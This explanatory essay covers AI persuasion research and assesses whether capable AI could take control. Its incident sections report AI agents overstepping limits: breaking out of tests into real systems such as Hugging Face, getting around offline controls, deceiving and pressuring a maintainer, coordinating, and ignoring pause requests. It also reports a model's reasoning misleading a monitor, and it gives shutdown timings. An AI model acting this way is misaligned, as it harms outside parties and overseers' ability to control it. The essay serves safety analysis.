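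These ratings measure how far material spread, and nobody measured whether it changed any opinions. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the Russian operatives asked ChatGPT to find incidents for which they could falsely take credit, so their reports of success are unreliable. OpenAI also sees only the campaigns that use its models and that it catches, so a campaign that changed many minds without attracting attention would be missing from the record.

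### What the studies leave untested

The biggest gap in the experiments is that they don't cover long relationships. Strangers typically talked for seven to 14 minutes, whereas some people talk to the same chatbot every day for years. Even *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a study of repeated bad advice, took each participant only about 40 minutes. If a monthly conversation always added 13 points and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect survived to the next month, the effect would level off at about 22 points just after each conversation. It would shrink instead if people learned to distrust the chatbot, as the quiz takers did, and could be larger if their trust grew.

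Researchers could test this with volunteers who agree to use an assistant for six months, knowing that it will sometimes argue for a position. The positions should be harmless, such as which of two museums deserves a grant. One group's assistant would never argue for a position, a second group's would do so once, and a third group's would do so every week. Afterwards, the researchers would tell all the volunteers which arguments had been planted.

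Averages are also a poor guide to the risk from an AI that needs to persuade only one person, such as an engineer with access to a server. Suppose 20 people could each grant that access and an AI has a 5 per cent chance of persuading each of them. If the chances are independent, it has a 64 per cent chance of persuading at least one. If every request needs approval from two people and the AI tries ten separate pairs, its chance falls to about 2.5 per cent. The real figure could be higher, because an argument that persuades one colleague may well persuade the other. An AI agent has already tried to pressure a software maintainer during a test.

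*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) comes closer to this situation. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 or a person tried to steer a single participant towards a policy, and the participant's values were either revealed to the persuader or hidden. But the researchers had assigned those values, and only 184 trials remained after exclusions, so the experiment can't show how well AI would exploit what a real person cares about.

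A better version of the AI-box game would fill part of this gap. Several hundred gatekeepers could each receive £100, which they would keep only if they refused to reveal a harmless password. Each would be randomly assigned to face either an AI or a skilled human persuader. Independent researchers would read every conversation. Employers could run a similar test with staff who have agreed to occasional simulated attacks, as many already do with fake phishing emails.

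Actions that harm the person who takes them are the hardest to study, because researchers shouldn't trick people into hurting themselves. Researchers could instead test whether AI helps people do something they already want to do but keep putting off, such as saving money or getting vaccinated, by checking bank or clinic records a year later. That would show how much AI can influence important behaviour, but not how easily it could persuade people to act against their own interests.

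Transcripts of such experiments, labelled with their results, could be used to train more persuasive models. Partly for this reason, the UK AI Security Institute, which supported the 2026 comparison with experts, does not let researchers share most of the conversations with outsiders. Outside researchers could still check the findings if the institute let them run their analyses on its computers and take away only the totals.

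## Assessing whether capable AI could take control

A takeover means an AI has control that humans can no longer take back. An AI that persuaded one engineer might gain access to one server, but that would not be a takeover. Public warnings are often vaguer than this definition. In November 2026 Eli Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer control its future within three to 12 months. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee's complaint that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

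A deliberate takeover would need four things:

- aims at odds with people's
- the ability to act outside the setting that developers intended
- access to money, machines or allies
- a way to survive human attempts to stop it

### The incidents of 2026

Until 2026, people mostly argued about these conditions from theory. Then several developers disclosed that their models had entered or attacked real outside systems during tests. The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and China's Moonshot AI. The table covers incidents described by Anthropic, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in its *Incident Report*, and by OpenAI in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the OpenAI incident, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

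| Case | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security tests, disclosed July to September | Models entered real systems in four incidents, covering seven runs | Anthropic found the cases later in its records; one model had stopped by itself |
| AISI's security test, July | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | An outsider rejected harmful code, and staff ended all runs within an hour of an alert |
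| OpenAI's security tests, July | Agents worked together for days and entered another company's systems | Staff investigated unusual activity and began stopping the tests |
| OpenAI's training run, September | One agent got limited internet access | Staff stopped the run by hand |

The security tests took place under unusual conditions. Testers had told the models to attack a practice target and had switched off safeguards that released models have. Some tasks were close to impossible. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but OpenAI's agents obtained a limited amount of private data.

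### Aims at odds with people's

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argues that being intelligent is different from wanting something, and that people who fear AI domination confuse intelligence with the drives that evolution gave humans. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, reply in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers train a modern AI until it performs well rather than writing its goals, so it may end up with drives that nobody chose. It could also seek power without valuing power for its own sake, because access and resources help with almost any goal.

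Most of the incidents fit Pinker's view of motives, and they show that a model can do harm without any ambition to rule. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to evade oversight. It blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. AISI's agents deceived people without being told to, because deception seemed to help with the task.

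OpenAI's July case is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began gaining access and gathering information that might be useful to the group. One agent held back from an action it recognised as unauthorised, and within six minutes another told it to go ahead. But these aims grew out of pursuing a test score. Many agents carried on for days after finding the right answer because they wrongly believed the scoring required more.

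The models had not simply misunderstood where they were. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Claude Mythos 5 often attacked in replays even when it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't lower the attack rate. In Anthropic's own replays of a different incident, the model stopped, but only after receiving unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

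The tendency varies greatly between models, which supports the view that alignment (getting an AI to act as people intend) is ordinary engineering. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's replays of the AISI case, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. In a simulation of one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 took harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer Claude models.

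Thirty per cent is still a lot. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave outside a simulation. Anthropic's pre-release checks also hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. To take over, an AI would need aims that last beyond one task and favour keeping control from people, and none of the incidents clearly shows such aims.

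### Acting outside the intended setting

Sceptics expect isolation to be an effective barrier because developers decide what a model is connected to. In several of these cases, the models already had internet access. AISI had allowed it on purpose, and Anthropic's models had it because of a faulty set-up. But OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to keep them offline, in both July and September.

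How often models misbehave depends heavily on whether they have the opportunity. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found only the seven runs in its four incidents, or about one in 70 million. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of AISI's test, or 21 per cent. Most of the 481 million runs offered no comparable chance to do harm, so the one-in-70-million rate doesn't measure how models behave when they get one.

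AI companies can improve how they isolate their models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, behind several layers of separation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. But UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems in October.

To keep running after its developer shut it down, a model would need a copy of its own weights (the billions of numbers set during training), enough chips to run them and someone to supply the electricity. Gaining access to another computer is far from securing all of these.

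### Intelligence and power

Many sceptics think an AI would fail at this point. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its environment. People can limit an AI's power even while its capability grows, for instance by refusing to let it move money without approval. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that a system will have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones.

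In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that extra intelligence helps less with long-range plans because the world is too unpredictable. A computer can calculate where a shell will land, but it can't predict who will be defence minister in ten years. People using AI tools for short tasks could therefore compete with an AI pursuing a long-term strategy. An AI would also depend on the people who run power stations and chip factories, and replacing them with robots would face ordinary manufacturing delays.

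Those who expect a takeover reply that an AI has advantages no human conspirator has had. It could think faster than people, run many copies of itself and share what each copy learned. On Todd's estimate of ten GPT-5-level workers per chip at $2 an hour, a workforce of a million would need 100,000 chips:

100,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours = about $1.75 billion a year

A successful company could afford that, and so could a thief who stole on a very large scale. But a customer renting 100,000 chips without explanation would be hard to miss, so such an AI would do better to use chips its owner was already paying for.

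Yudkowsky and Soares also expect an AI to get people to act for it by paying, tricking or persuading them. If they are right, the AI's dependence on people is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because it would need the cooperation of only some people in useful positions. Experiments on persuasion make limited help of this kind plausible, but they have not tested anything as demanding as recruiting staff to betray an employer.

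Barak and Edelman's argument depends on people's AI tools remaining available and loyal. Defenders have such tools. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the replay was a favourable test, because OpenAI had improved its monitors after studying that same incident.

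AI defenders can also make the same mistakes as the AI they monitor. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated. Other safeguards would have caught it.

Evidence on coordination is mixed. Anthropic's incidents each involved a single copy of a model, but an agent in AISI's test left offers of help that later agents found and used. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated effort lasting several days, in which OpenAI's agents divided up work and shared discoveries. The agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. This level of coordination is enough to make a group of agents more dangerous than any one of them alone, but it is far below what running a country's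 infrastructure would require.

### Whether people could stop it

People regained control in all the cases above, though sometimes by luck. In AISI's test, a software maintainer noticed the harmful code and rejected it, despite pressure from invented people. A member of the public who had suspicions opened the code only in a protected environment. AISI writes that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would hold against a more capable agent.

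Detection was often slow. One of Anthropic's incidents took place in January 2026, but the company didn't discover it until August. At OpenAI, a team had noticed some of the agents' behaviour in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July didn't know its significance. Undetected cases are missing from the record, so the fact that people stopped every known incident is weaker evidence than it seems.

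The September incident gives the clearest timings. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic shut-off failed and staff had to end the run themselves. The last column of the table shows how much work an AI could do in each interval if it worked ten times as fast as a person.

| Step | Time taken | Human working time at ten times speed |
|---|---|---|
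| From the breach to the alert | up to 15 minutes | up to 2.5 hours |
| From the alert to a person reviewing it | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| From the alert to the end of the run | 2.5 hours | 25 hours |
| From a stop order to no further output, under the system OpenAI has since built | up to 35 seconds | about 6 minutes |

The new system removes most of the delay after someone decides to stop a run, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to notice a problem or make that decision.

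After ending that run, OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the model involved. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's admission that its safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe enough, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. Work restarted 11 days later, on 1 October. OpenAI had announced an earlier pause in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. During the September pause it also cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had deceived users more than its predecessor and pushed ahead without permission, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

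OpenAI's pause counts against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether rivals applied comparable standards. But this was one company suspending its own work for less than two weeks, after its staff had discovered the problem. A longer halt across the industry would be much harder, especially if hospitals and banks relied on the systems. OpenAI has since proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, but has left open how to enforce them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body for early 2027.

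These incidents are strong evidence that models can disregard the limits of a task and reach outside systems, but little evidence about whether an AI could gain lasting resources. None of them was a small-scale takeover. The models were pursuing exercises that people had set, people recovered every system they lost, and so far they have been able to shut the models down. OpenAI calls its July case a "warning shot", which is fair if the next models are more capable and safeguards improve more slowly than the models do.

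### Losing control without an explosion

An AI might take control without an intelligence explosion. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, argued this in a 2015 blog post, *Risks from general artificial intelligence without an intelligence explosion*. An AI at roughly human level could already have badly specified goals, seek resources to achieve them and copy itself across many computers. She also expected researchers to be tempted to skip isolating it from the internet because doing so would be inconvenient. Slower progress would help only if institutions used the extra time, and she doubted that governments and universities would keep up even with a change that took years.

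AI could also gain control without planning to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. The paper compares this with states that can neglect their citizens because they live on oil revenue.

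If an organisation handed a tenth of its remaining human decisions to AI every year, people would make 35 per cent of its decisions after ten years and 12 per cent after 20. No single year would look like a takeover, but by then the organisation might have nobody left who could do the work. In a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar outcome in which leaders keep their formal authority but find that they no longer control what their institutions do.

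Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably reply that organisations usually want to control the systems they use, because uncontrolled systems lose them money and customers. People also keep their votes and property rights, and slow adoption gives them time to notice a problem. But a firm can keep control of its own AI while competition pushes every firm to employ fewer people, and voters can lose influence even if each system obeys its owner. People could therefore lose control gradually without any AI having hostile aims. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman make the related argument that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

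### What sudden progress would change

An intelligence explosion would mainly shorten the time between a warning and the danger. AISI detected its incident on 28 July and published its investigation of the model's alignment on 23 October, 87 days later. At 14 ECI points a year, the best models gain about three points in that time. If five years of progress fitted into one, they would gain about 17, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. By the time the investigation was published, the model it examined would be far behind the ones people needed to worry about.

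An intelligence explosion would also change who does the safety research. Smith argues on Noahpinion that the AI, not human researchers, would then decide what its successors valued. Researchers could still use AI to help them if they could check its work, but checking is harder when a model's stated reasons can mislead a monitor, as happened in Anthropic's tests.

According to Mowshowitz, Christiano predicted in November 2026 that AI could take over within six to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Only two to four investigations as long as AISI's could be run one after another in that time. Mowshowitz thinks it possible but unlikely that human decisions will stop being able to change the outcome in 2027. Such short estimates rely heavily on recent forecasts of very fast AI research, so they share the uncertainty of those forecasts.

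Steady progress would give people more chances to learn from failures, which is the sceptics' best reason for optimism. But people can only learn from failures they notice, and they might lose influence gradually, without any incident that a security team could detect.

### Multiplying the probabilities

People often estimate the chance of takeover by multiplying the chances of its steps. A deliberate takeover could have five steps: someone builds a capable enough AI, its aims conflict with people's, it gets outside its intended setting, it gains resources, and it survives attempts to stop it.

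| Chance of each step | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

Modest disagreements about each step therefore multiply into an enormous disagreement about the total. Multiplying the figures is correct only if each one is the chance of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened. An AI that has already escaped and gained resources is probably very capable, so it is more likely than an average AI to survive a shutdown.

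Suppose controlling advanced AI is either hard or easy, and both are equally likely. If it is hard, each step has a 90 per cent chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. Considered alone, every step has a 50 per cent chance. But the chance of all five is:

½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ = about 30 per cent

That is ten times the 3 per cent that comes from treating the steps as independent. One step can also make later ones less likely. An early escape, for example, may lead people to tighten security, as OpenAI did.

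A chain also covers only one route. If there were three independent routes, each with a 3 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 9 per cent. With ten routes, it would be over 25 per cent. But real routes overlap, and several might fail together if people could reliably shut down any system.

Sceptics can abuse the method by adding steps. Splitting each of five 80 per cent steps in two and assigning 80 per cent to each half cuts the combined probability from 33 to 11 per cent, when each half should have been assigned about 89 per cent. Another mistake is to treat an optional step as necessary. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes the case for catastrophe as a chain from intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, and rejects it because nobody had observed any of the three. But a step that nobody has observed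 yet may still happen, and refuting the explosion would remove only one route to takeover, leaving those that Krakovna and Kulveit describe.

People who believe AI could take control can abuse this kind of assessment by telling a detailed story in which every step seems likely. Each added detail makes the story more convincing even though it makes the whole story less probable. They can also answer every objection by proposing another route to control, without checking whether it depends on the same doubtful step.

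The calculation is more useful for choosing safeguards than for predicting the future. If every step had an 80 per cent chance, the total would be 33 per cent. Better shutdown systems that cut the AI's chance of surviving to 20 per cent would lower the total to 8 per cent. Those systems would help much less against gradual disempowerment, where people might still have an off switch but be unable to manage without the AI.
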